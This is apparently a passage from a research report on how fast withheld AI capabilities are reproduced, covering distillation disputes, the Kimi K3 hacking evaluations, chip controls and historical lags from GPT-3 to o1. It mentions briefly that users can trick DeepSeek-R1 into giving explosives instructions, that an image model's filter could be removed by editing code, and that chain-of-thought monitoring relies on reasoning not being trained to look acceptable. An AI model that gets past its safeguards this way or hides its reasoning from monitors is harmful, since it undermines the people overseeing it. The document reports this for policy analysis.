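Donated computing has a similar effect. By the formula, Leahy could not have afforded to copy GPT-2 on his own budget of €600 to €800 until early 2024, but Google lent him the chips.

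The cost formula is therefore best read as an upper limit. It gives the date by which a group could train the model alone if no one had released an equivalent sooner. The first match by a rival depends on a few companies that can already afford the work, and the first open-weight match depends on whether one of them is willing to publish its weights.

Some dangerous abilities need little computing power even when first developed, so computing requirements do little to delay their reproduction. Pilz and colleagues point to AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which needed about a thousandth of the computing that GPT-3 did. They think similar biological design tools could matter for weapons development. A developer withholding such a model would have to rely on keeping its data and method secret to delay others.

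### More actors catch up while the leaders move on

Cheaper training helps the leaders too. Pilz and colleagues describe this with two functions. The first turns money, *i*, into computing operations, *b*, and depends on the hardware. The second turns operations into performance, *p*, meaning a direct measure such as the error in predicting text, and depends on the algorithms:

$$b = f_{\text{hardware}}(i), \qquad p = f_{\text{algorithms}}(b) = f_{\text{algorithms}}\big(f_{\text{hardware}}(i)\big).$$

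As both functions improve over time, a given level of performance costs less, so more actors can reach it (the *access effect*). A given amount of money also buys more performance (the *performance effect*), which benefits everyone who trains models, including those with the most to spend.

In a hypothetical case, a large AI company, a medium-sized firm and an individual each have a fixed budget. At first, none can build a model that writes working exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw. The large company can after one round of efficiency gains, the medium-sized firm after two, and the individual after three. By then the large company has something considerably stronger.

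This suggests a developer that withholds a model could use the delay to prepare defences. By the time small groups have the withheld capability, the developer should have a better model, which it could use to look for flaws that attackers would exploit with a weaker one. Pilz and colleagues recommend this kind of defensive use but describe two situations where it fails. Some fields have a performance ceiling, beyond which a better model is no more useful, so small groups eventually catch up. Other fields favour the attacker. Even with an excellent protein predictor, defenders may not find a cure for a toxin that somebody designed with a worse one.

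Pilz and colleagues first assume that budgets stay constant, that everyone gets the efficiency gains at the same time, and that nobody can use a model they did not train. They then drop each assumption. The largest investors had been doubling their spending on training every two years, and under the cost formula each doubling of *C* adds one halving time to the wait of anyone whose budget stays the same. A small group with a constant budget would therefore need about nine months longer to reach the frontier of 2028 than it needed for the frontier of 2026. Competitors whose spending grows as fast as the largest investors' would not face this extra delay.

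The second simplification depends on what developers publish, and the third on whether they sell access or release weights.

### Knowing the goal and the method

Publicity, which Cottier ranked first among the causes of GPT-3's spread, also gives competitors a target. After Anthropic released Fable 5, its first model of the Mythos class for general use, Jie Tang, the founder of the Chinese company Z.ai, said publicly that Z.ai would probably have an open model to rival it before the end of the year, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*. Tang could make that plan without knowing how Anthropic built the model, because he knew that it existed and roughly how good it was.

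Developers now publish less about how they build their models. OpenAI described GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues expect unpublished improvements to spread only through leaks, independent discovery and, above all, employees who change companies. The cost of reproducing a capability then falls more slowly for outsiders than for the leaders, so reproduction takes longer.

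But other developers still publish a great deal. Karpathy's $73 run used an openly available dataset, and many of its improvements came from a public contest to train a small model as fast as possible. Large Chinese open-weight models are now an important source of methods. *Kimi K3*, a set of third-party notes on Moonshot AI's July 2026 model of that name, lists the model's training stages and the software components Moonshot released. A company that keeps its method secret can slow others only to the extent that nobody else has published an equally good one.

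### What the papers leave out

Much of the work in training a model is finding out why the code doesn't run. Leahy gives an example in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*. Google had first lent him several separate chips, and according to its documentation, a certain function would accept a list of them. His program worked on one chip and crashed on two. The error message didn't help, so he searched his own code for hours before he checked Google's and found that nobody had written that part of the function. He solved the problem by using a block of chips that Google had already connected, which anyone who had trained models at Google could probably have told him to do in a minute.

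Mistakes like this may take a student some evenings to fix, but at the frontier they can waste a training run worth millions, so experienced staff save money as well as time. Karpathy found that settings tuned on a small model did not always suit a larger one, and he advises checking them at full size, so developers cannot avoid the problem by experimenting only on small models. His $73 covers one successful run, but not the experiments that led to it or his own time.

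Once someone writes the knowledge down, *L* can shrink very quickly. Karpathy's training program has about a thousand lines and comes with instructions, and Thomas took his model code from a textbook. Someone repeating their work in 2026 can avoid Leahy's mistakes. There is no reason to expect *L* to fall steadily, as prices roughly do, because its decline depends on an expert deciding to publish or moving to a competitor.

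### Learning from another model's answers

Distillation can replace some of this know-how. A developer sends a stronger model a large number of prompts, saves the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. The developer doesn't need the stronger model's weights or details of its training. It still needs chips and a capable model to start from, but the answers provide examples of good work that would otherwise take human experts or a lot of trial and error to produce.

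It is ordinary for a company to distill its own models. IBM, as cited by ASIS, an association of security professionals, describes the goal as a more compact model that mimics a larger one. Moonshot did something similar within Kimi K3, distilling the abilities of specialist models for different domains into a single model, according to notes on its training. The dispute is about training on a competitor's answers, which the leading US companies' terms of service forbid.

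Withholding a model almost completely prevents distillation, because outsiders cannot get its answers to train on. From April to June 2026 only Anthropic's partners could question Mythos Preview, so a rival would have needed one of them to pass on the model's answers. Large-scale distillation can start only when a developer sells access to the public. It therefore helps rivals match a model sooner after general release, but should do little to speed up reproduction before then.

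A company can also sell a model while blocking certain answers. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests using classifiers, separate programs that check what users ask for. If rivals train their models largely on answers they can buy, this filtering might keep the blocked ability out of those models as well as away from users. The results for Kimi K3 look like an example, though there are other possible explanations.

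### Kimi K3 and the missing exploits

Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, launched Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (Axios, 2026) reports that developers preferred K3's work on the visible parts of websites to that of every leading US model in blind comparisons run by the testing company Arena. But Moonshot itself acknowledged a "noticeable gap in user experience" compared with Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in its announcement, quoted in Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*.

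A week later the British AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published hacking results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test was ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark of 41 real flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The model receives a flaw and must turn it into an attack. It gets credit for stages along the way, such as crashing the program or reading its memory. The last stage is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any program on the victim's machine.

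The other test was a cyber range called The Last Ones, which simulates a company network of about 20 computers. A full attack has 32 steps and takes a human expert about 20 hours.

| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Flaws taken to code execution, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached on the cyber range, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

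Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had been the best open-weight model at hacking until then. The 76% and GLM-5.2's zero are from The Decoder's account of the results, *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

Chance cannot explain the difference in code execution. A model with no successes in 41 independent tries could plausibly have a true success rate of up to about 7%, far below the leaders' 49%. Kimi K3 still finished the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest models, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The institutes ran only a selection of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and the simulated network had no defenders.

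The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3 may have learned mostly from Claude's answers on general knowledge, programming and agent tasks. Anthropic's classifiers would have blocked most advanced hacking questions, so a collection of Claude's answers would contain few exploits. The institutes tested the US models with such safeguards turned off, so they measured abilities that ordinary customers could not have bought or copied. This would explain why Kimi K3 was close to the leaders on general tests but far behind them on exploits.

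The explanation is plausible, but the results would look much the same if Moonshot had copied nothing. An exploit requires several stages in a row, so a model that is worse at each stage does far worse overall. A strong model that completes each of four stages 84% of the time succeeds in half of its attempts, while a model that completes each stage 40% of the time succeeds in about one in forty. Kimi K3 may have been behind at difficult technical work in a way that easier tests did not reveal. Some commentators similarly complained that Chinese developers train their models to score well on popular benchmarks and get worse results in general use.

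Moonshot may also have spent less effort on exploits. Web development has many paying customers, whereas training a model to attack browsers requires special tasks that a company might not bother to build, or might avoid for safety reasons. GLM-5.2's failure to reach code execution doesn't show why Moonshot's model was weak at exploits. The security firm Graphistry suspected that GLM-5.2 was also distilled, from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and Z.ai did not respond to Axios' request for comment. The two models could share a weakness because both learned from filtered answers or because both were some months behind.

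Comparing subjects would give better evidence, because an evaluation of one subject cannot separate the effect of filtered answers from that of task length and difficulty. If filtered answers are the cause, Kimi K3 should do badly in other areas that Anthropic blocks, and reasonably well on equally long and difficult tasks that Anthropic allows.

### The accusation and the fifteen days

The distillation dispute began before Kimi K3. On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of "industrial-scale distillation attacks" (date from Fudan University, 2026; quotation from PC Gamer, citing the Financial Times). In an April memo, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, made a similar accusation against foreign groups, mainly in China. The State Department then named the same three companies in a cable, according to TechRadar's *‘Extraction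 and distillation’*.

On 22 July Kratsios accused Moonshot of covertly distilling US models on a large scale to build Kimi K3. *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) identifies Fable 5 as the main alleged target. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes a reply from Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee. Xian wrote that Fable had gone public on 1 July and Kimi K3 had launched on 15 July, which would mean Moonshot had trained a frontier model in "JUST 15 DAYS".

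Xian's dates leave out Fable 5's first release. Anthropic released the model on 9 June, withdrew it on 12 June under a US government order, and restored it on 1 July. Moonshot therefore had about five weeks between the first release and its own launch, and could have had access for about half of that time. That is far too short to build a model of this size from nothing, but two or three weeks might be enough to add another model's answers in the last phase of training, after the long and expensive phase is over. The accusation also covered other US models, some of which had been on sale for longer. Xian's answer makes it unlikely that Kimi K3 owes most of its ability to Fable 5, but it doesn't rule out a smaller contribution, or a larger one from earlier Claude models.

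Researchers quoted by Shen objected that the US officials had not backed up the claim, and that using a model's output would not be theft of intellectual property because the output has no copyright. China's Ministry of Commerce denied that Chinese companies had distilled US models, but in the same statement called distillation common in both countries, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, a translation from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Without records of who asked Claude what, outsiders cannot tell how much distillation there was or how many months it saved.

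### Stolen weights and parallel work

US officials called the alleged distillation stealing and "a heist", but they did not say Moonshot had taken Anthropic's weights. Distillation only gives a rival a head start on training, whereas stealing the weights would end the replication interval that day. Pilz and colleagues list competitors, governments and large terrorist groups among those who might try to steal weights.

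The thief would still need machines to run the model. Kimi K3's weights, stored at half a byte per parameter, take up about 1.4 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 44 top gaming graphics cards. Morningstar puts the price of the Nvidia hardware needed to run it well at $4 million to $6 million per rack. That price would stop most individuals, unless they rented the machines, but not a government or a large criminal organisation.

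Security cannot help if a rival is already close to the same result. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, worked out a form of encryption that lets strangers exchange secret messages without first sharing a key, and GCHQ kept it secret. Three researchers at MIT found essentially the same method in 1977 and published it, with no leak or announcement to guide them, so secrecy gained only four years.

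AI companies are even more likely to reach the same capability at about the same time, since they buy similar chips, hire from the same universities and scale up their models at a similar pace. Three days after Kimi K3's launch, Alibaba, a Moonshot investor, previewed a model with 2.4 trillion parameters, which it said was second only to Fable 5. Alibaba must have started work on that model long before it could see how Kimi K3 performed. Axios reported in June that the Chinese security company 360 Technology said it had its own version of Mythos, though a company's untested claim is weak evidence that its model matches. When several developers are this close, an announcement has little effect on how soon the first rival matches the model, because most of the work is already done.

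### Chip controls and measures against distillation

Governments can try to delay reproduction by restricting its inputs. The United States bars the sale of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to Chinese companies. Under the cost formula, a group that pays twice as much for the same computing waits one halving time longer, or about nine months at GPT-2's rate. A large company is more likely to run short of chips than of money. If it can get only a quarter of the chips it needs, a three-month training run takes a year, unless it finds a more efficient method. Export controls do not stop it from using better algorithms, which accounted for much of the recent fall in the cost of reproducing GPT-2.

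Kimi K3 is hard to interpret as a test of these controls. Yu (2026), in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk*, writes that it came close to the leading US systems although Moonshot had comparatively little computing power. That suggests the controls had not kept a Chinese developer far behind. But Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot bought servers with banned GB300 chips, which belong to the Blackwell line, and used others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". Stan (2026), in *White House*, adds that officials had been examining a loophole that let companies ship advanced chips to Chinese subsidiaries abroad. If the allegation is true, Moonshot got around the controls, so Kimi K3 is weak evidence of how long they would delay a company that could not.

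Measures against distillation were newer. In the April memo, the White House promised to share information about distillation campaigns with US AI companies and help them coordinate a response. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that by July the administration was preparing to act against covert distillation while continuing to support open-weight models in general. Companies can also ban suspicious accounts or limit how many questions a customer asks, but honest customers with large workloads can look much like someone copying the model.

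Nobody seems to have measured how many months chip controls or efforts to stop distillation add. If the accusation against Moonshot is correct, the company kept distilling for months after Anthropic had publicly named it. If the accusation is false, stopping distillation would not have delayed Kimi K3. The British institute estimated that open models trailed in hacking by six to ten months at the start of 2025 and by four to seven months in 2026, with chip controls in force throughout. The lag might have shrunk further without the controls, but there is no comparable group of Chinese developers with unrestricted access to chips to check this against.

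## How long reproduction took from GPT-3 to the first reasoning models

GPT-2 took about six months to reproduce, and the times for later models varied widely. The table lists five well-documented cases between May 2020 and January 2025, with months counted from each model's announcement. GPT-3, GPT-4 and o1 are OpenAI language models, and DALL-E 2, also from OpenAI, makes pictures from written descriptions. AlphaFold 3, from Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs, predicts the shapes of proteins together with the molecules that attach to them.

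| Model and announcement | What the developer kept back | First rival match | First open-weight match | How people judged equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 28 May 2020 | Weights, training data and code | Gopher, December 2020: 7 months | OPT-175B, May 2022, approved researchers only: 23 months. BLOOM, 12 July 2022, anyone: 25 months | Language benchmarks; for BLOOM, mainly size and purpose |
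| DALL-E 2, 6 April 2022 | Weights, and at first public access | Google's Imagen, 23 May 2022: 1½ months | Stable Diffusion, 22 August 2022: 4½ months | Human raters for Imagen; informal comparison for Stable Diffusion |
| GPT-4, 14 March 2023 | Weights, data, size and method | Claude 3 Opus, 4 March 2024: 12 months | Llama 3.1 405B, 23 July 2024: 16 months | Combined scores on many benchmarks |
| AlphaFold 3, 8 May 2024 | Weights and code | Chai-1, 9 September 2024: 4 months | Chai-1, non-commercial use: 4 months. Boltz-1, 17 November 2024, any use: 6 months | Accuracy of predicted structures |
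| o1, 12 September 2024 | Weights, method and the model's raw reasoning | DeepSeek-R1-Lite-Preview, 20 November 2024: 2 months | DeepSeek-R1, 20 January 2025: 4 months | Maths, programming and science tests |

### GPT-3 and its unpublished equals

GPT-3 seems to have taken by far the longest to reproduce, but only if we count from its release to that of a downloadable equivalent. Cottier's study for Rethink Priorities treats downloadable equivalents separately from reproductions in general. He spent about 500 hours on it and consulted some 30 people, 17 of whom had experience building large language models. He called a model "GPT-3-like" if it predicts text piece by piece and took at least 10²³ computing operations to train. Because that threshold measures training compute rather than ability, he also compared benchmark scores where he could find them.

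Cottier counted nine GPT-3-like models that other developers had built before Meta released OPT-175B, none with widely available weights. The capability was therefore spreading among companies for most of the 23 months between GPT-3 and OPT-175B. The public's wait was due more to developers' unwillingness to release their models than to the difficulty of building them.

Building a model like GPT-3 was still hard without a lot of money. Computing was the main bottleneck, followed by expertise. By one estimate, computing cost 16 times as much as salaries in a typical project, with a 90% range of 3 to 81 times. Collecting the raw text was cheap by comparison. Money could partly replace skill, and skill could partly replace money. A developer with a computing budget of $2 million would have needed the staff and hardware of one of the top three to seven laboratories. With $10 million, it could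 have afforded more failed runs and would have needed only about four people with two years' combined experience.

OPT-175B gives an idea of what the work involved. In *OPT*, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) report that they trained it on 992 Nvidia chips and that hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts in two months. Several times the model's error rose sharply, and they had to return to an earlier saved copy and lower the learning rate. When neither model was given worked examples, OPT-175B roughly matched GPT-3 on ten tasks and did worse on three. Cottier estimates that the final run cost $1.7 million, a seventh as much as GPT-3's, partly because newer chips did more computation per dollar.

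BLOOM was the first model of this size that anyone could download after accepting a licence. Hugging Face's *Introducing The World's Largest Open Multilingual Language Model* (2022) credits more than 1,000 researchers and a computing grant worth about €3 million from French research agencies. Its developers trained it on 46 human languages, and Cottier did not regard it as clearly better than GPT-3. A reader with a stricter standard could instead count LLaMA, which Meta announced in February 2023 and offered only to approved researchers. Meta reported that a version with 13 billion parameters beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks. Somebody leaked the weights about a week later, 33 months after GPT-3. The open-weight interval for GPT-3 is therefore 23, 25 or 33 months, depending on whether approved access counts and how good the copy has to be.

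OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for selling access instead of publishing the weights: it needed the revenue, few others could afford to run such a large model, and it could respond to misuse more easily. It reviewed each customer's application before launch and cut off uses such as spam and harassment. It also gave outside researchers access, including the Middlebury group that had tested GPT-2 on extremist propaganda.

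After about two years of this, OpenAI reported that misuse often took different forms from the ones it had feared most. That was useful to know and hard to learn without real customers. However, the main defences built in that time were reviews, monitoring and bans, which could not stop someone from running BLOOM on rented machines.

### Pictures and proteins

This problem recurred faster with DALL-E 2. OpenAI first admitted a limited group of users, citing risks such as fake pictures of real people, and began charging in July 2022. It spent the months in between improving its filters. Google matched the model within seven weeks with Imagen, judging by human raters, who preferred Imagen's pictures. Google kept Imagen closed too, partly because its training data contained biased and harmful material. The start-up Stability AI then published Stable Diffusion, which OpenAI's improved filters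 did not cover and whose own filter users could switch off by editing a few lines of code.

Whether Stable Diffusion was as good as DALL-E 2 is debatable. People compared the two by looking at their pictures, and many found DALL-E 2 better at following complicated instructions. For someone making fake photographs, that difference probably mattered less than being able to run Stable Diffusion without a filter.

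With AlphaFold 3 the commercial motive was stronger. Isomorphic Labs designs drugs, and the free public website allowed only non-commercial work with a short list of small molecules. DeepMind also consulted more than 50 outside experts about biosecurity and other effects before the announcement, but nobody seems to have used the months afterwards to build a defence against misuse of protein models. Debate in those months was mostly about scientific openness, because *Nature* had published the paper without the code.

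The start-up Chai Discovery reported in September 2024 that its Chai-1 model placed small molecules correctly in 77% of cases on a standard test, against 76% for AlphaFold 3. Baidu had announced a similar model, HelixFold3, about ten days earlier. Boltz-1, from researchers at MIT, is often called the first open equivalent because companies could use it freely. Licence terms matter to drug companies but not to someone trying to make a poison, so for misuse the delay in reproducing AlphaFold 3 was four months rather than six. DeepMind gave academics access to the code and weights on 11 November, six days before Boltz-1 appeared.

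### GPT-4's year in front

GPT-4 led Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale computed from many benchmarks, for roughly a year, longer than any model since. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* dates the end of that lead to February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus overtook it. Claude 3 Opus has a February date in its version label, but Anthropic released it on 4 March. A rival could have equalled GPT-4 earlier without passing it, so matching it on this index took at most about twelve months from its release. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before announcing it, so its real head start was seven months longer.

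Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B reached the level of the first GPT-4 in July 2024, after about 16 months, according to Epoch AI findings that TIME reported that November. But SemiAnalysis, which studies the chip and AI industries, averaged four benchmarks and concluded that the same Llama model had only caught up with GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker OpenAI model. By its scores, an open model first drew level with a leading closed one in December 2024, when DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 against 95.5 for GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released seven months earlier.

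In its technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI again gave both competition and safety as reasons for secrecy. There was also some preparation. In a comment to the US government, OpenAI (2024) described working with Microsoft to find and stop state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. It had also funded early projects that used AI for cyber-defence. It proposed giving operators of critical infrastructure early access to dangerous models, much as security researchers give a maker time to fix a flaw before they make it public.

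That proposal came a year into GPT-4's interval and concerned future models. GPT-4 itself gave defenders little reason to hurry. OpenAI tested whether the model helped people plan a biological attack and found no significant added risk.

### DeepSeek-R1 as a reproduction of o1

o1 was the first widely known *reasoning model*, meaning one trained to work through a problem at length before it answers. The text it writes while doing so is its chain of thought. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) explained that customers would see only a summary of this text. OpenAI wanted to monitor the raw version for signs of manipulation, which works only if it does not train the model to make its reasoning look acceptable, and it did not want to show users the unfiltered result. It also listed "competitive advantage" among its reasons. A rival could have used the raw reasoning as training material.

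DeepSeek found a method that did not need it. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, started with a model they already had, DeepSeek-V3 Base, and gave it problems whose answers a program can check. Reinforcement learning then made successful answers more likely. The steps for their first version, R1-Zero, were as follows:

1. The model writes 16 answers to the same question, each with its reasoning.
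2. A program checks whether the final answer is right, or whether the code passes its tests. It also rewards the correct layout, but not any particular way of reasoning.
3. Each answer's reward $r_i$ becomes an advantage $A_i$, which compares it with the other answers in the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}.$$

4. The training program adjusts the weights to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, limiting how far each step can move the model.

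Suppose four of the 16 answers are right and earn 1, while the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If a hard question had only one right answer among the 16, that answer's advantage would be 3.9, so a rare success has a larger effect.

The settings in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) imply about 5.3 million graded answers over the whole run. R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a hard mathematics exam for US school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. During training, its answers grew longer and it began to check and correct its own work. But its answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek added several thousand readable examples of reasoning and further rounds of training to make the final R1.

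Hiding the chain of thought therefore protected less than OpenAI may have hoped. OpenAI had announced that reinforcement learning on chains of thought worked, and that results kept improving with more training and more thinking time. Google and DeepMind had got the same kind of hint from GPT-3. DeepSeek also had a head start because in early 2024, before anyone outside OpenAI had seen o1, it had published the algorithm for comparing answers within a group.

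How close was the match? DeepSeek (2024) announced a preview of R1 on 20 November with "o1-preview-level performance" on two mathematics tests. The comparison was with o1-preview, the weaker version that OpenAI had put on sale in September. A forum post of the same day, *DeepSeek beats o1-preview on math, ties on coding; will release weights*, judged it weaker on other tasks. The finished R1 can be set against the scores that OpenAI had published for both versions of o1:

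| Test | o1-preview | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, one attempt per problem | 44.6% | 74.4% | 79.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (expert-level science), one attempt | 73.3% | 77.3% | 71.5% |
| Codeforces rating (competitive programming) | 1,258 | 1,673 | 2,029 |

R1's lead over o1 on AIME was less than one problem on a 15-question exam, and R1 trailed even o1-preview on science. Each company tested its own model under its own conditions, so small differences mean little. Overall, R1 roughly matched o1 on problems with checkable answers, the kind DeepSeek had trained it on.

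WeirdML, a less familiar test, suggests a much longer interval. It asks models to write programs for 19 odd machine-learning tasks and lets them improve their code over five tries. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, neither R1 nor an improved version from May 2025 reached o1's level on it. Three other Chinese developers had only matched DeepSeek, so no open model had caught up eleven months after o1-preview. By its own account, the post extrapolates from very little data, but its finding is consistent with *How far behind are open models?*, which compared 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged further on those with secret questions. If R1's scores on popular tests overstated its ability, the four-month estimate is too short.

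OpenAI ran its own safety tests on o1-preview and put the model on sale the day it was announced, and outside defenders had no exclusive access to it before then. They had four months before anyone could download R1, but there is little sign that they used that time for anything specific. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that users can trick R1 into giving dangerous instructions, such as plans for making explosives, and that further training could weaken its protections.

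### Whether the intervals got shorter

In order of announcement, the open-weight intervals were 25, 4½, 16, 6 and 4 months, counting BLOOM as the reproduction of GPT-3 and Boltz-1 as that of AlphaFold 3. The later case was reproduced faster in eight of the ten possible pairs. This is weak evidence of a trend, because a random ordering would produce eight or more such pairs about 12% of the time. For the first rival match, the count is only six of ten, and a random ordering would produce at least that many about 41% of the time. The open-weight count also drops to five or six if WeirdML is used to judge when o1 was matched.

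The choice of cases makes reproduction times seem more likely to be shortening than they are. A list that ends in early 2025 can include a model from September 2024 only if someone matched it within about five months. It can include a slow reproduction of a 2020 model but would miss an equally slow one of a 2024 model, because that wouldn't have happened yet. Models not yet matched should be listed as taking "longer than" some number of months, as WeirdML does for o1, but lists of famous reproductions rarely include such entries.

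Failed attempts are also missing from the data. EleutherAI tried to copy GPT-3 but produced a much smaller model of 20 billion parameters, and less prominent failures probably left no trace. Secret successes have the opposite effect and make reproduction look slower than it was. If DeepMind had never disclosed when it finished Gopher, the first rival match for GPT-3 would have appeared to take twelve months instead of seven, because the next GPT-3-like model Cottier found dates from May 2021. Cottier estimates that OpenAI also delayed its GPT-3 paper by four months and DeepMind its Gopher paper by nine.

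Comparing the lengths of these intervals directly is risky because the tests of equivalence differ so much. One test averaged scores on language benchmarks, another counted people's votes on images, and another measured how accurately a model positioned a molecule in a protein. The work required also differed. GPT-3 and GPT-4 were general models whose rivals had to repeat an enormous training run, whereas o1's rival could add a stage of training to a model it already had.

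The open-weight interval fell from 25 months for GPT-3 to four for o1, but the decline was uneven. A steady decline would have halved the interval about every 20 months, giving about 12 months for DALL-E 2 and 8 for GPT-4. The actual intervals were 4½ and 16 months. Only AlphaFold 3's interval was close to this trend.

GPT-3 and o1 differ most in whether the first rival to match them went on to publish model weights. DeepMind had Gopher, a better model than GPT-3, after seven months but did not publish its weights. DeepSeek roughly matched o1 after two months and published the weights of a better model two months later. If DeepMind had published Gopher's weights, GPT-3's interval could have been about seven months, close to GPT-2's, and most of the apparent decline since 2020 would disappear.

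## The measured lag of open-weight models behind closed ones

Famous cases are too few and too different to show whether reproduction is getting faster. Several research groups have instead given the same tests to many open-weight and closed models and compared when each kind reached a given score. Most of their estimates for 2026 put open-weight models four to seven months behind, though one comparison found a lag of eight to ten months on benchmarks with secret questions.

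These figures describe how far open-weight models trail closed models, most of which were for sale. They don't measure how long others take to reproduce a particular withheld capability after its announcement, but they give a developer a rough idea of how soon anyone will be able to download a model like its own.

### Computing a lag

Researchers compute a lag by finding the first closed model that scored at least as high as a given open-weight model and counting the time between their releases. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 on the ECI in data that Epoch AI published that May. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro had come close in October 2025 with 150.2, but the first closed model to reach 151.6 was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5 and was released on 18 November 2025. Kimi K2.6 was therefore 153 days, or about five months, behind.

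ECI scores are uncertain by several points, so Kimi K2.6 may have been as good as Gemini 3 Pro. In that case, the lag should be measured from the release of the first closed model that was clearly better. The lag was 4.3 months if that model was GPT-5.2 Pro (154.2, released on 11 December), or 2.4 months if it was GPT-5.3 Codex (155.9, released on 5 February).

The result also depends on the day of the measurement. Let $O(d)$ be the best open-weight score on day $d$, and $F(t)$ the best closed score on an earlier day $t$. The lag on day $d$ is

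$$\text{lag}(d) = d - \max\{\,t : F(t) \le O(d)\,\},$$

the time since the closed frontier was last no better than today's best open-weight model. It grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model, and then it drops suddenly. In data that Epoch AI collected on 1 September 2026, GLM-5.2 was 7.9 months behind on 15 July. Kimi K3 launched the next day and was only 4.4 months behind.

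A lag computed this way measures the age of the closed models that open ones have already matched. A developer deciding whether to withhold a model wants to know how long others will take to match it, which nobody can measure until they have done so. If the newest closed models are unusually hard to match, the measured lag will not reflect this for months.

### General capability

Epoch AI published its first estimate of the average lag in October 2025. It found that since January 2023 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of 3.5 months (90% interval 1.1 to 5.3) and seven points in score. To measure the lag in months, Epoch plotted the best scores of each group against date and averaged the horizontal distance between the two lines, counting models as equal if their scores were statistically indistinguishable. The lag varied widely over the period. By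 this rule, an open-weight model took about 14 months to match GPT-4, and the gap briefly closed altogether in mid-2024.

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had lagged closed ones by an average of four months, or eight points, since January. This time it computed the lag for every day from 1 January to 28 May. To allow for uncertainty, it repeatedly drew random samples of the benchmark results and recalculated all the scores. Epoch counted an open-weight model as having caught up with an earlier closed leader if the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5% of these recalculations.

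That rule is lenient, since a model that scores lower in nine out of ten recalculations still passes. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model's own score to be higher, the average lag rose to six months. Six months fits better with the growth of the index, because the best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and an eight-point gap therefore equals nearly seven months of progress at the frontier.

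The table uses the September data to repeat the calculation for other models that were the best open-weight models when they came out. It applies the strict rule and treats Kimi K3's launch as its release date. If it instead used 27 July, the date by which Moonshot planned to publish the weights, Kimi K3's lag would be 4.7 months.

| Open-weight model | Released | ECI | First closed model at or above that score | Lag in months |
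|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 139.7 | o1, 17 December 2024 | 1.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated | 28 May 2025 | 142.0 | o1, 17 December 2024 | 5.3 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 25 July 2025 | 144.8 | o3, 16 April 2025 | 3.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 146.1 | o3, 16 April 2025 | 6.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | 148.2 | GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | 5.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | 151.0 | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | 5.0 |
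| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 152.0 | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | 6.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro, 5 March 2026 | 4.4 |

Kimi K2.6's score is slightly lower here than in May because Epoch AI recalculates the whole index as new results come in. The lag for DeepSeek-R1 runs from the release of the full o1 in December; counting from OpenAI's announcement of o1 in September gives four months. Tiny differences in score can change a lag. The Qwen model scored 0.14 points above Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, released on 31 March 2025, so its lag runs from the next model above it, o3. With a slightly lower score, it would have been 3.8 months behind instead of 3.3.

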